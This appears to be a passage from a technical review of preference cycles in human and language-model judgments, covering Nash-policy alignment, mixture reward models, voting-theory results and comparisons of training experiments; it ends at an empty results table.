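A mixture model's better predictions are only limited evidence that the preferences come from several orderings. Chawla and colleagues did not compare their mixture with a general preference model, and they acknowledge that their method can't distinguish several components from correlated noise. The votes in Chatbot Arena suggest that such noise is common.

Correlated noise can break strong transitivity because it makes choices between similar items unusually decisive. But if the noise is normally distributed, it can't produce a majority cycle like GPT-OSS 20B's, however strong the correlation.

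In addition, the only evidence for the components is the choices themselves. Chawla and colleagues suggest looking for the same components in the models' written reasoning or internal activations.

The factual tasks give a further reason for caution, because they show that a component can be a persistent factual mistake rather than a system of values. City populations and half-lives have correct answers, yet eight of the 14 factual results show several components, which Chawla and colleagues call structured confusion. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B's main component ranks Denver 41st of the 50 cities, while two others, with a combined weight of 41%, rank it third. Denver is actually the 19th largest city in the country.

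### People's choices in moral dilemmas

The last row of the table comes from the Moral Machine, an experiment that asked people what a self-driving car should do when a collision is unavoidable. Chawla and colleagues used dilemmas with one potential victim on each side and found three components.

| Share of comparisons | Who the component tends to protect |
|---|---|
| 59% | Children and pregnant women, at the expense of executives and criminals |
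| 26% | Law-abiding, high-status people such as doctors and executives, at the expense of children and pregnant women |
| 15% | No clear pattern |

The first two look more like moral outlooks than mistakes, so this is some of the best evidence that a single ordering can hide real disagreement among people. But the percentages are shares of comparisons, because the method draws a component for each comparison without using the rater's identity. The same figure could result if a quarter of participants always favoured high-status people or if every participant did so a quarter of the time, and a developer would have stable rater types only in the first case.

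Having several components doesn't imply a majority cycle either. The component with a 59% share would decide every pair unless its preferences were sometimes weak, as in the example of an emphatic minority and a mild majority. Chawla and colleagues report transitivity and held-out tests only for the language models, so these tests don't show that the human choices contain cycles or that three components predict those choices better than one.

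### Cycles among model judges

Developers often use language models instead of human raters to judge answers, and these models' preferences also form cycles. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, asked three models to choose between long answers to the same question. They report that GPT-4o violated transitivity 4.7% of the time, Llama-4 12.2% and Gemini-2.5 15.3%. Coin flips would give 25%. They do not say how many triples their rates are based on. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports a rate of 10.8% for a Llama 3 judge with 8 billion parameters.

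Many of these cycles probably come from the order in which a judge sees the responses. A judge that always picks the first response will produce a cycle if it sees A before B, B before C, and C before A, whatever the responses contain. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found that judges' violations of transitivity were strongly correlated with this position bias. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) tested three judges and found that swapping the order of the two answers reversed their choice on 24% to 45% of items.

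More capable models seem to form fewer cycles. Across 20 models, *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the probability of a cycle. Excluding the six models with the strongest position bias weakened the correlation only slightly, to −0.60, so position bias is unlikely to be the whole explanation. This evidence is weaker, though, because the rank correlation among the remaining 14 models was no longer statistically significant.

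Cycles in judges' preferences can distort leaderboards. Some leaderboards compare every model with the same baseline. Xu and colleagues found that the resulting ranking can depend on the choice of baseline, so they instead compared all 20 models with one another and fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the results.

These cycles are weak evidence about people. In tests by Jahan and colleagues, Gemini-2.5 formed cycles about three times as often as GPT-4o, but the two matched human choices almost equally well, at 68% and 69%. A judge's cycle could reflect real disagreement among the people whose writing and ratings shaped the model, or it could equally come from position bias or confusion. At most, researchers can use it to help choose which responses to show to human raters.

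The cycles still matter to a developer who trains a policy on a judge's choices, because the training data will contain them even if the people it is meant to represent are perfectly consistent and agree with one another.

### Why existing datasets leave the question open

The earlier tests for the source of a cycle need complete triples from identified raters, many raters per pair, and ideally some repeated comparisons. Few datasets meet even some of these conditions.

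Jha ran into this problem while studying how much preference labels depend on who provides them. He could not use two of the four datasets he considered. In PRISM, only one person rates each conversation, and HelpSteer2 combines its raters' scores without recording who gave them.

MultiPref is more useful, because two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of its 10,461 comparisons. The two experts gave different verdicts on about half of them. Jha also found that the two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of the 2,885 comparisons where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts. Because annotators differ in these ways, the same population needs to judge every pair.

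But four labels per pair are too few to detect most cycles. If four independent raters judged each pair in the population of four rankings, a strict majority of raters would match the population's majority on all three pairs only 12% of the time. About 270 raters would be needed for a 95% chance of correctly identifying the weakest majority, the 55% who prefer C to A.

A larger dataset isn't necessarily better for finding cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* contains 1.3 million comparisons, but at least 95% of them come from Reddit and Stack Exchange. In those, one comment counts as preferred to another if it was posted later and still has a higher score. Preferences based on this rule can't form a cycle, because that would require a comment to have a higher score than itself.

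Researchers who want to train models on cyclic preferences have built their own datasets by switching criteria between comparisons. Zhang and colleagues made four such test sets, each with 216 to 363 examples. Because the cycles were constructed, these sets cannot show how often people's preferences form a cycle.

### Rare cycles and near-certain cycles

These modest rates do not contradict the Luce-model theorem by Liu and colleagues, because *TASTE* measures cycles among only four images. The theorem applies to large sets of responses, in which a limited panel almost certainly produces a cycle somewhere.

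The number of possible cycles grows quickly with the number of responses, because four responses contain only four triples but 100 contain 161,700. In *TASTE*, 11.7% of the sets of four contained a cycle, so at least 2.9% of all triples were cyclic. At that rate, 100 responses would contain about 4,700 cyclic triples. Even if only one triple in 10,000 were cyclic, we would still expect about 16. A developer with many responses per prompt should therefore expect some cycles, even if any given triple is unlikely to be cyclic.

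Most of those cycles may not affect which response is best. About three quarters of the online polls had a Condorcet winner, even though voters usually had many options. The polls with a winner had an average of nine options and 33 ballots. By comparison, in simulations with 25 voters who rank the options at random, about 36% of elections with seven options and 48% of those with ten have no Condorcet winner.

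The theorem also assumes that the number of raters stays fixed as the number of responses grows. Myers's figures suggest that adding voters removes most cycles, but his polls do not have hundreds of options. Researchers could partly test this effect with the sushi data, in which thousands of people ranked the same ten items. If cycles became much rarer as the panel grew from five people to several thousand, sampling would probably have caused most of them. Any that remained would be more likely to be real majority cycles.

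## What one model should do when its raters disagree

A Nash policy can be useful even when a cycle comes from combining the preferences of consistent raters. Suppose a developer knows that every rater in the population of four rankings is consistent, and also knows each group's size and utilities. A mixture reward model can then describe the raters perfectly. But if everyone has to share one language model, the developer must still choose whether it produces A, B, C or some mix of them. A Nash policy is one way to choose. The alternatives are other rules for combining preferences, such as maximising average reward, and a developer can apply any of these rules to the same mixture.

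### Five policies for the same raters

The table compares the policies from earlier sections. As before, raters get a utility of 1 from their first choice, m from their second and 0 from their last. The utilities shown use m = 0.5. The last column gives the highest share of comparisons that any rival policy could win if it also had to treat everyone alike.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average utility | Worst-off group | Best rival wins |
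|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A (highest average reward if m < 1/3) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.525 | 0 | 55% |
| Always B (highest average reward if m > 1/3) | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.55 | 0 | 60% |
| Best for the worst-off group | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 53% |
| Nash policy | 57% | 14% | 29% | 0.50 | 0.29 | 50% |
| Each rater's favourite | 45% | 40% | 15% | 1 | 1 | 22.5% |

The Nash policy does poorly on both measures of welfare. It gives the least weight to B, which has the highest average utility at m = 0.5. The raters who rank B first are the largest group, at 40%, and the worst off. Their expected utility is 0.29, compared with 0.57 to 0.71 for the other groups.

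The Nash policy's average utility of 0.50 is no better than that of picking a response at random. This is true of any cycle of three when m = 0.5, because a response's average utility then equals its average win rate against the other two, and the Nash policy breaks even against all three. In this example, always producing B gives a higher average utility than the Nash policy for every m, at 0.40 + 0.30m compared with about 0.36 + 0.29m.

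The Nash policy's advantage is in the last column, where it does best among the policies that treat everyone alike. If a developer released a model that always produced B, 60% of raters would prefer one that always produced A. A company competing for users has an obvious reason to care whether most raters would prefer a rival model. Being hard to outvote is less obviously a standard of fairness, because a policy can meet it and still serve the largest group badly.

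### How much average utility a Nash policy can lose

One example can't show how the rules compare in general. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how badly each method can do in the worst case, using a concept from voting theory called distortion. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the trained policy's average utility, for the population that makes this ratio largest. A distortion of 2 means that the policy always achieves at least half of the best achievable average utility.

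One of the main welfare arguments for the Nash policy starts by assuming that every rater has a reward function. Each rater gives every response a utility between 0 and 1, and prefers x to y with probability σ(β · (u(x) − u(y))), where β sets how decisive raters are. When β = 4.6, a rater picks a response with utility 1 over one with utility 0 99% of the time. This is a mixture reward model with as many rater types as necessary.

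With unlimited comparisons, the Nash policy's distortion is exactly:

(β / 2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

Gölz and colleagues prove that a single Bradley-Terry reward has a distortion of at most the square of this number if the developer draws the two responses in each comparison independently and the policy is free to move away from the reference model. The table shows both results as the share of the best possible average utility that each method is guaranteed to achieve.

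| β | Chance of picking the best response over the worst | Nash policy | Single reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 92% | 85% |
| 2 | 88% | 76% | 58% |
| 4.6 | 99% | 43% | 18% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 20% | 4% |

The single reward may do better than its bound in the last column, which nobody has shown to be exact. But when β is large, its distortion is still at least about β, roughly twice that of the Nash policy.

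No method can guarantee more than the Nash policy does if each rater provides one comparison and there are many responses. Suppose β = 4.6 and about 19% of raters give one special response a utility of 1 and everything else 0. The other 81% give the special response 0 and everything else 0.1. The minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one cancel out, so comparisons between any two responses split 50–50. The special response has an average utility of 0.19 and the others 0.08, but the data don't reveal this difference, so a developer could only find the special response by luck. Weakening the majority's preference further raises the ratio between these averages to the bound of 2.34.

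The proof that the Nash policy never does worse than this is short. Let U(π) be a policy's average utility. Because the logistic curve is steepest at zero and flattens as the gap grows, a policy's win rate limits how far its utility can fall behind a rival's:

P(π ≻ π′) − 1/2 ≤ β · [U(π) / 4 − ℓ · U(π′)], where ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2) / β

The 1/4 is the slope of the logistic curve at zero, and ℓ is its average slope between 0 and β. Let π be the Nash policy and π′ the policy with the highest average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons against any rival, so the left side cannot be negative when the rival is π′. Therefore U(π′) / U(π) is at most 1 / (4ℓ), which is the formula above. A Bradley-Terry reward only guarantees that its top response does well against the average response in the data. The proof for the single reward has to compare both that top response and the best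 response with the average, so the same factor enters the bound twice.

The gap between the methods widens when a penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model. In a simplified version of an example from Gölz and colleagues, with β = 4.6, 96% of raters assign utilities of 0.2 to X, 0 to Y and 1 to Z, while the other 4% assign 0, 1 and 0. X beats Y about 69% of the time. But because of the minority, Y beats Z 4.9% of the time, while X beats Z only 4.4% of the time. So if nearly all the comparisons involve Z, the fitted reward ranks Y above X.

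This is harmless if the policy can produce Z. But if the reference model almost never produces Z, the penalty limits the policy to X and Y, and the reward favors Y, even though Y's average utility is 0.04 and X's is 0.19. The Nash policy's rivals face the same restriction, so the game mostly compares X with Y, and X wins. In examples like this, the distortion of a single reward can grow exponentially with β. If the developer does not choose the two responses in each pair independently, the distortion has no limit. The Nash policy keeps its original guarantee in every case.

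These results are strong, but they have three limitations. First, the extreme examples depend on a mismatch between the responses raters compared and those the reference model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly a single reward can perform when the two match.

Second, the Nash policy is the best a developer can do only if comparisons aren't linked to raters. In the 19% example, a developer who saw several choices from each rater would notice that a few people almost always pick the special response, and could learn its true value. The researchers extend their lower bound to several comparisons per rater, but only for methods that give little weight to a response that loses to every other. A mixture reward model used to maximise average reward doesn't have to meet that condition, so it could do better than the Nash policy.

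Third, the guarantee no longer holds when raters never waver. Without wavering, the data don't show which preferences are weak, and distortion grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of responses, even for methods that randomise. Nobody wavers in the population of four rankings, so the bound gives no guarantee there. At m = 0.5, the Nash policy still achieves 0.50, which is 91% of the best possible 0.55, but always producing B achieves the full 0.55.

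### Why average reward is hard to replace and hard to learn

A developer could try to maximise the average reward directly instead of guaranteeing a share of its highest value. Shirali and colleagues argue that this is the only natural target for a shared policy. They reject the worst-off rule because adding a constant to one type's rewards can change which policy the rule selects without changing any predicted choice. They apply the same test to every other rule.

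Suppose two equally common types of rater give response X rewards of 1 and 5, and response Y rewards of 2 and 2. A rule called Nash social welfare (related to the Nash policy only in being named after John Nash) multiplies the rewards, so X scores 5 and Y scores 4. If we add 10 to the second type's rewards, X scores 1 × 15 = 15 and Y scores 2 × 12 = 24. This reverses the ranking, though no rater would choose differently. Averaging the rewards keeps X ahead, by 3 to 2 before the change and 8 to 7 after it.

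Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the types' rewards passes this test. The proof doesn't determine the weights. The researchers weight each type by its share of the population because any other weights would count some people more than others, which needs a strong justification.

The result covers only rules that score a response using the types' rewards for that response alone. According to a footnote in the paper, Borda scores also pass the test, but they escape the theorem because they depend on the other responses too. The same is true of the Nash policy, which uses only choice probabilities, and of the rule that minimises the largest regret. So the argument eliminates the worst-off rule in its usual form, but a developer still needs another reason to prefer average reward to a Nash policy.

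Average reward is also difficult to learn, and anonymous comparisons cannot reveal it. The proof starts with any population, multiplies everyone's rewards by 100, and adds indifferent people until the original raters make up only 1% of the total. The average rewards stay the same, but 99% of the choices are now coin flips. With a large enough multiple, the data look the same whichever response has the highest average.

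What a developer can learn depends on what else the data record.

| Information about raters | What a developer can learn |
|---|---|
| None | Not even the ranking by average reward |
| Pairs of choices by the same person | An approximate correction for disagreement |
| A choice from every type on every comparison | The policy with the highest average reward |

Pairs of choices, like the repeated comparisons described earlier, show how much the chance of choosing A over B varies between people. Direct preference optimisation treats the average rater's choice probability as if it were the average choice probability across raters. The correction uses the measured variation to estimate the gap between the two. In practice, the two choices in a pair can come from different prompts, and a model trained on such pairs estimates the variation for any one prompt.

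Shirali and colleagues give a method that learns the best policy without first fitting rewards, provided that every type labels each comparison. It keeps only the comparisons on which all types agree. Suppose one type's reward for A is 3 higher than its reward for B, and another type's reward for A is 1 lower than its reward for B. The two types agree 29% of the time, and when they agree, they choose A 88% of the time. That 88% is σ(3 − 1), so we can recover the sum of the two gaps, and hence their average, from the unanimous choices.

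Discarding the rest wastes data, but the researchers prove that with more than three types, any direct method of this kind that is guaranteed to find the best policy must ignore every comparison on which the types disagree. In the population of four rankings, the groups disagree on every pair, so the method would have no data. The researchers conclude that the solution is to replace direct training with separate reward models, which require more training and storage. A developer who wants the highest average reward therefore has a good reason to use a mixture, even if everyone gets the same policy.

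### The Nash policy as a voting rule

Another defence of the Nash policy rests on its properties as a voting rule rather than on utilities. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that Nash learning from human feedback implements maximal lotteries, provided that an indifferent rater counts as half a vote for each response. Developers rarely record indifference, but the result still holds if indifferent raters choose at random, though not if they tend to pick the first response they see.

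The connection matters because economists have studied maximal lotteries in detail. In 1950, Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining voters' rankings into one can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. *Jackpot!* relies on Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt's 2020 result that maximal lotteries are the only rule to satisfy versions of those conditions that allow for randomness.

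One benefit of the Nash policy is that adding a duplicate response doesn't change how often it produces the others. Adding a close copy of B to the population of four rankings changed the response with the highest Borda score from B to A, but the Nash policy would still produce A 57% of the time and C 29%, and would split the remaining 14% between the two copies of B. This is useful in practice because language models can produce many rewordings of the same answer. Average reward would have the same advantage if the developer could measure it.

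Another of the conditions is independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the example *Jackpot!* gives, adding a third colour should not change the winner, because nobody's choice between the first two depends on it. The Nash policy meets this condition because the original winner still beats every other option. In a cycle, though, the property is weaker than its name suggests. With only A and B available, the Nash policy always produces A, but when C is added it produces B one time in seven.

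The policy can also, perversely, give a response a smaller share when more raters prefer it. If 70% of raters prefer A to B instead of 60%, and nothing else changes, A's share falls from 57% to 44%, while C's rises from 29% to 44%. A's larger lead makes B a weaker competitor, so the policy needs less A to counter B and more C to counter A.

Raters can exploit this kind of behaviour. Suppose 15% of all raters, drawn from the group that ranks B over C over A, pretend to rank C first and B second. The measured majority for B over C falls from 70% to 55%, and the Nash policy becomes 25% A, 25% B and 50% C. At m = 0.5, the group's expected utility rises from 0.29 to 0.50. This weakens the claim that the Nash policy reflects what people really want, but it is no reason to return to a single reward, because raters can manipulate Borda scores too.

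Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) ask in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* how much of the good behaviour depends on the game's exact payoff. They replace the win probability t with an arbitrary function Ψ(t) and look for conditions that guarantee two properties. Condorcet consistency means always producing a Condorcet winner if there is one. Smith consistency means producing only responses from the Smith set, the smallest group whose members all beat every response outside it.

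| Property | Condition on the payoff |
|---|---|
| Condorcet consistency | Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) when t < 1/2, and Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) when t > 1/2 |
| Smith consistency | Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) when t < 1/2, and Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for every t |

The result for Smith consistency assumes that Ψ has no jump at 1/2. The first property requires only that Ψ score a majority loss lower than a tie and a majority win at least as high as a tie. The second requires gains and losses to balance, so that a 60% win raises the score above that of a tie by as much as a 60% loss lowers it. The ordinary win probability and the log-odds both meet these requirements.

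Both properties therefore hold even when the preference model makes large errors, as long as it correctly predicts which response the majority prefers in each pair and its probabilities for A over B and B over A add up to 1. Shi and colleagues warn that several preference models in use do not guarantee the second condition.

Position bias could violate it badly. Suppose three responses form a cycle and each beats a fourth, D. A biased judge gives the response shown first a 60% chance of winning when it is the better of two in the cycle, but only 10% when it is the worse. When D is shown first, it has a 45% chance against any of the three. If the trained policy's response is always shown first, any response in the cycle wins only 40% of the time against an even mix of the three, counting ties as half. The policy therefore does better against that mix by always producing D, even though D loses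 to all three. Showing the judge both orders and averaging the results would avoid this.

This freedom in the payoff is also a weakness, because the axioms do not determine what to do within a cycle. Shi and colleagues show that a payoff that depends only on which response wins the majority, and not on the size of that majority, is also Smith consistent. In the population of four rankings, it leads to equal shares of A, B and C, the best policy for the worst-off group. The usual Nash policy is Smith consistent too, so this criterion cannot determine which of the two is fairer.

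### Whether strength of preference should count

These results don't settle the moral disagreement over whether raters who care more should have more influence. Supporters of average reward think they should. In the example about summary length, they would give up a compromise that one type of rater slightly prefers to produce summaries that another type strongly wants.

Shirali and colleagues also use a survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and the small group affiliated with neither party, and treated the four possible answers, from very likely to not at all likely, as responses for a model to choose from. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward and was the first or second preference of Republicans and of the unaffiliated group. The milder answer next to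 it had the highest Borda score, although no group ranked it first. A modest change in how often raters saw each answer was enough to change the Borda winner.

Critics can reply that these methods measure how consistently people choose, not how strongly they feel. Suppose a careful rater picks A over B 95% of the time, and a hurried one picks B over A 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model gives the careful rater a reward gap of 2.9 and the hurried one a gap of 0.4, so the careful rater counts about seven times as much. The careful rater may care more about the choice, but may also just have paid more attention.

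Asking people directly how much they care would give them a reason to exaggerate. Giving each person one vote avoids both this problem and the problem with less direct measures of how much people care, and many people value it for its own sake.

The Nash policy is a partial compromise. When raters waver over close choices, a weak preference adds less to a response's majority than a strong one does, so the policy's average utility can't fall too far behind. But if raters never waver, mild and strong preferences count equally. This seems acceptable for questions of taste, where the stakes are similar for everyone, but it is harder to defend for the advice about college grants described earlier, where one answer slightly annoys most users and another costs a few of them a great deal. A developer usually knows something about the stakes in such cases from other sources, and should not rely on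 how often raters hesitate to infer them.

### Whether a random answer is a fair compromise

Liu and colleagues think a policy that mixes responses protects minorities, especially on prompts that ask for an opinion rather than a fact. A model that gives millions of people the same opinion could do more harm than one whose answers vary. If no response beats all the others, picking one for everybody also seems arbitrary. A lottery at least gives every group in the population of four rankings some chance of getting its favourite.

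The obvious objection to a lottery over answers is that each user receives only one, and a user who gets their last choice is no better off because someone else was luckier. Choosing at random also works poorly when a question has a correct answer. If a cycle contains an accurate answer and two appealing but inaccurate ones, mixing them means sometimes giving false information on purpose.

Even people who like lotteries may object to this one, because its odds come from the sizes of the majorities and bear little relation to how many raters favour each response. B is the first choice of 40% of raters but appears 14% of the time. With two responses and a 60–40 split, the Nash policy always produces the more popular one, although a developer might want to show each in proportion to its support. Changing the payoff can't reliably fix this. Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth payoff guarantees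 a unique solution that matches a chosen target distribution, even if the Bradley-Terry model is true.

The model can instead pick a rater at random and produce that rater's favourite. In the population of four rankings, this gives A 45% of the time, B 40% and C 15%. At m = 0.5, the average utility is 0.52 and the worst-off group gets 0.375, both higher than under the Nash policy. Raters also have no reason to lie about their favourite. Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that choosing a voter at random is the only kind of rule that has this property and never selects an option that everyone likes less than another.

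However, a policy that always produced A would beat this one 53% of the time. The method also requires data on raters' first choices, which pairwise percentages don't show, and it can work badly when there are many responses and nearly everyone has a different favourite.

The case for variety is much stronger when users can choose among several answers than when they must accept the first. If users of the Nash policy can ask for a second draft and keep the one they prefer, their average utility rises from 0.50 to 0.69, while a model that always produces B stays at 0.55 however many drafts they request. Producing each answer equally often would do better still, giving every group 0.72.

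### Whether a majority can overrule a strong objection

If 51% of raters prefer one response to every alternative, that response is a Condorcet winner, and a Nash policy will always produce it. Mixing therefore does not protect the other 49%, even if they object strongly.

In the earlier example, 70% of raters slightly like a response and 30% strongly dislike it, with utilities of 1 and −4, compared with 0 for the alternative. The response wins 52% of comparisons, so the Nash policy always produces it. Average reward and the worst-off rule would both choose the alternative. This is probably the clearest case in which the choice of rule matters more than cycles, because two responses can't form a cycle.

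The distortion bound does little to protect the minority. If we rescale these utilities to run from 0 to 1, the disliked response averages 0.70 and the alternative 0.80. The ratio is only 1.14, even though 30% of raters get 0 instead of 0.8. Gölz and colleagues acknowledge that high average utility is necessary but not sufficient when people disagree. The ratio also depends on where zero is set. Adding 1 to every utility would lower it to 1.06 without changing anyone's situation.

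Defenders of majority rule can fairly reply that protecting strong objections can give a small group a veto. The worst-off rule ignores group size, so a handful of raters outraged by accurate information about vaccines could make the model avoid it. Average reward reduces this danger but does not remove it, since a small group can still prevail if its measured rewards are large enough. A majority vote is at least predictable, and no group can gain influence just by being angrier.

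A developer can exclude some responses, such as threats or dangerous instructions, before counting preferences, and then choose among the rest by majority rule. This protects people from the worst outcomes without giving every minority a veto. But someone still has to write the list of exclusions, and they can't work out what belongs on it from comparisons between responses.

### Combining a mixture with a game

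A mixture reward model can supply the pooled percentages for a Nash policy. Gölz and colleagues assume this arrangement in their proofs, except that the developer in their model observes the percentages directly and doesn't have to fit the types.

Separating the groups lets the developer correct for an unrepresentative panel of raters. Suppose the share of people who rank B over C over A is 10 percentage points lower among the model's users than among the raters, and the share who rank A over C over B is 10 points higher. Reweighting the groups gives majorities of 70% for A over B, 60% for B over C and 55% for A over C. The cycle disappears, and the Nash policy always produces A. The developer could not make this adjustment with a general preference model trained on pooled comparisons, because it doesn't separate the groups.

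A developer can also use a mixture to decide what to ask a user. Suppose the model first asks whether a user prefers B or C. Those who prefer B must rank either A > B > C or B > C > A. Within this group, 57% prefer B to A and everyone prefers B to C, so B is a Condorcet winner. Those who prefer C are evenly split between C > A > B and A > C > B, and either A or C suits them well. Asking this one question removes the cycle and, at m = 0.5, raises average utility to 0.775, compared with 0.50 for the Nash policy and 0.55 for the best single response. No group gets less than 0.5.

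Developers need to know where a cycle comes from if they want to personalise responses, but not if they have already decided to give everyone the same Nash policy. In the mostly cyclic population described earlier, which has the same pooled percentages, the cycle is stronger among users who answer the same question by saying they prefer B to C. Of these users, 86% prefer A to B and 79% prefer C to A. If people instead choose at random with the pooled probabilities, their answer doesn't help predict their other preferences.

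If users' own preferences are cyclic, the developer could fit a separate general preference model for each type of user and train a Nash policy on each model. This would allow for both differences between people and cycles within one person's preferences. It would also need the most data, because the developer would have to link comparisons to raters, as for a mixture, and learn a preference probability for every pair of responses instead of a score for each response.

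## What training experiments show

Automated judges have preferred language models trained with game-theoretic methods over models trained on rewards, at best about 60% of the time. Mixture methods have recovered groups of raters that researchers had built into the data. But these results don't show that the gains came from handling cycles, or how either approach would perform on real people whose preferences form cycles.

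### Nash training and reward training on summaries

Munos and colleagues compared the two objectives on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a reward model and a general preference model, each with 3 billion parameters, on the same 92,820 human comparisons. On held-out comparisons, the preference model agreed with people at most 78% of the time and the reward model at most 76%. They then used these models to train copies of a smaller language model, T5X-L, for 10,000 steps each. A much larger model, PaLM 2 Large, compared every two trained copies by judging 2,000 pairs of their summaries.

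Nash-MD trains a policy against a blend of itself and the reference model. The table shows how often the judge preferred each version to the reward-trained policy.

| Reference model's share of the opponent | Win rate against the reward-trained policy |
|---|---|
| 0% (simple self-play) | 48.9% |
| 12.5% | 59.8% |
| 25% | 51.9% |
| 37.5% | 56.1% |
| 50% | 50.1% |
| 62.5% | 43.6% |
| 75% | 28.4% |
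| 100% (fixed opponent) | 14.8% |

The best version won 59.8% of comparisons, but the next setting won only 51.9%, which is too close to a tie to distinguish from one given the 2.3-point margin of error. Picking the best of several versions also makes the method look better than a typical run. Munos and colleagues say they did not aim to show that either method was superior. They did not tune the methods intensively. A full comparison would have to account for the quality of the preference and reward models.

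The penalties for moving away from the reference model also differed. The reward-trained policy's was 0.05, on the reward scale, and the Nash policies' was 0.008, on the probability scale. Near an even split, a small reward gap changes the preference probability by a quarter as much, so a penalty of 0.05 corresponds to about 0.0125 on the probability scale. By this measure, the Nash policies' penalty was about a third weaker, which could account for some of their advantage.

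The policy in the last row of the table used the same preference model and penalty as the others, so comparing them isolates the effect of the opponent. Training against a fixed opponent was clearly worse, but cycles may not be the reason. The trained policies soon beat the reference model almost every time, so further comparisons with it gave little information about how to improve. Munos and colleagues suggest that the policy may have learned to exploit the preference model's errors against that one opponent.

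The judge's verdicts on all 14 models were also close to a simple ranking. The best Nash-MD version beat each of the other 13. Four models in the middle, including the reward-trained one, formed cycles, but no majority in those cycles exceeded 51.2%. The experiment therefore shows no meaningful cycle among the models, although averaging across prompts could hide a cycle among responses to a single prompt.

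### Tasks with built-in cycles

Self-play can find the right mix of options when researchers build a preference cycle into the task. Swamy and colleagues combined, in varying proportions, three groups that each had consistent preferences over three options. Their self-play method came very close to the exact Nash policy, while a policy trained on a reward model typically settled on one option.

They also trained a simulated four-legged robot to move around a flat surface. Under their preference rule, any finishing position loses to positions in the 45-degree slice ahead of it, and within a slice, positions farther from the centre do better. No direction is best, and the robot's finishing positions traced full circles as training went on. Training achieved the balanced mix only on average over training, because the current policy kept moving around the circle.

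In the study's other tasks, self-play matched or beat the reward model when a true reward determined every preference, so an advantage for self-play does not require a cycle. Self-play did noticeably worse on some tasks when the researchers flipped some labels at random. It used the noisy comparisons directly, while the reward model could average out the errors.

In another task, the program had to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the total from the last quarter of each episode below a limit. Self-play did this more reliably than training with a reward model, but that model scored each moment separately. A single score for the whole episode could have represented the preference, so the result supports using a more flexible reward model, but not necessarily a game-theoretic objective.

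Both methods could request new comparisons throughout training. When Swamy and colleagues stopped updating the reward model partway through, the policy trained on it consistently did worse. If only the game-theoretic method received new comparisons, it could therefore do better for reasons unrelated to cycles.

None of these tasks used a language model. Zhang and colleagues tested their general preference model on written responses, using constructed cycles of three. A model that gives each response a single score can predict at most two thirds of the preferences in such a cycle correctly. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* describes a harder test, which adds a fourth response that beats the other three. A single-score model can then predict at most five of the six preferences correctly, or 83%.

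The hybrid model, which adds a scalar reward to the vectors, first learned which response was best, which raised its accuracy from about 50% to 75%, and then learned the cycle. It completed the first stage faster than a general preference model with four coordinates and ended with higher accuracy. A model with two coordinates failed to learn the cycle.

### Changing the preference model on ordinary data

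The ability to represent cycles has made much less difference on ordinary preference data. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* trained all three kinds of model on the same dataset of about 80,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a model must usually pick the correct answer from four.

| Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Gemma-2B-it | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry reward | 55.93% | 70.10% |
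| General preference model, two coordinates | 55.32% | 70.08% |
| General preference model, four coordinates | 56.40% | 69.69% |
| Hybrid, two coordinates plus a reward | 57.63% | 70.95% |
| Hybrid, four coordinates plus a reward | 57.12% | 70.67% |

Replacing the Bradley-Terry reward with a general preference model changed accuracy by between −0.6 and +0.5 points. The hybrid did better, by up to 1.7 points, but details of its design mattered almost as much. Removing the requirement that the vectors have length 1 changed the average by between −1.0 and +0.6 points, depending on the version.

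They also highlight the hybrid's results on questions with several equally good answers, where it scored 74.51% with the larger model, compared with 73.53% for Bradley-Terry. All the scores in this category are multiples of 1/102, so the improvement is one question.

The researchers then trained policies on each preference model with the same self-play algorithm. Keeping the algorithm fixed brings this experiment closer than the other language-model experiments to isolating the effect of cycles. GPT-4-Turbo judged the results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts. With preference models built from Gemma-2B-it, the policy trained on a Bradley-Terry reward won 40.9% of comparisons, and the one trained on a general preference model won 42.1%. With so few prompts, chance alone could produce this 1.2-point gap.

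The best policy used the hybrid with the schedule that introduces cycles gradually, and it won 46.8%, 3.2 points more than the nearest alternative. In the first of the three rounds, this schedule gives the cyclic part zero weight and doubles the weight of the ranking. The biggest improvement therefore came from a method that initially left cycles out. Doubling the ranking's weight also makes every preference more decisive, which might have helped on its own.

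Another experiment trained a larger policy, Gemma-2-9B-it, with the same preference models. GPT-4o-mini judged it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of everyday requests, with a correction for judges' tendency to favour long answers. The starting model won 38.4% of comparisons. Self-play on a Bradley-Terry reward, which cannot represent cycles, raised this to 48.8%. The hybrid with the gradual schedule reached 52.2%, so the Bradley-Terry reward alone achieved about three quarters of the hybrid's improvement.

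### Training against several opponents

If playing against one opponent helps, playing against several might help more. In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a policy against a weighted group of its own earlier versions. They started from Gemma-2-9B-it, ran three rounds of training with fresh prompts, and used GPT-5-mini as the judge. The table compares their method with direct preference optimisation and two existing game-theoretic methods, SPPO and INPO.

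| Method | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
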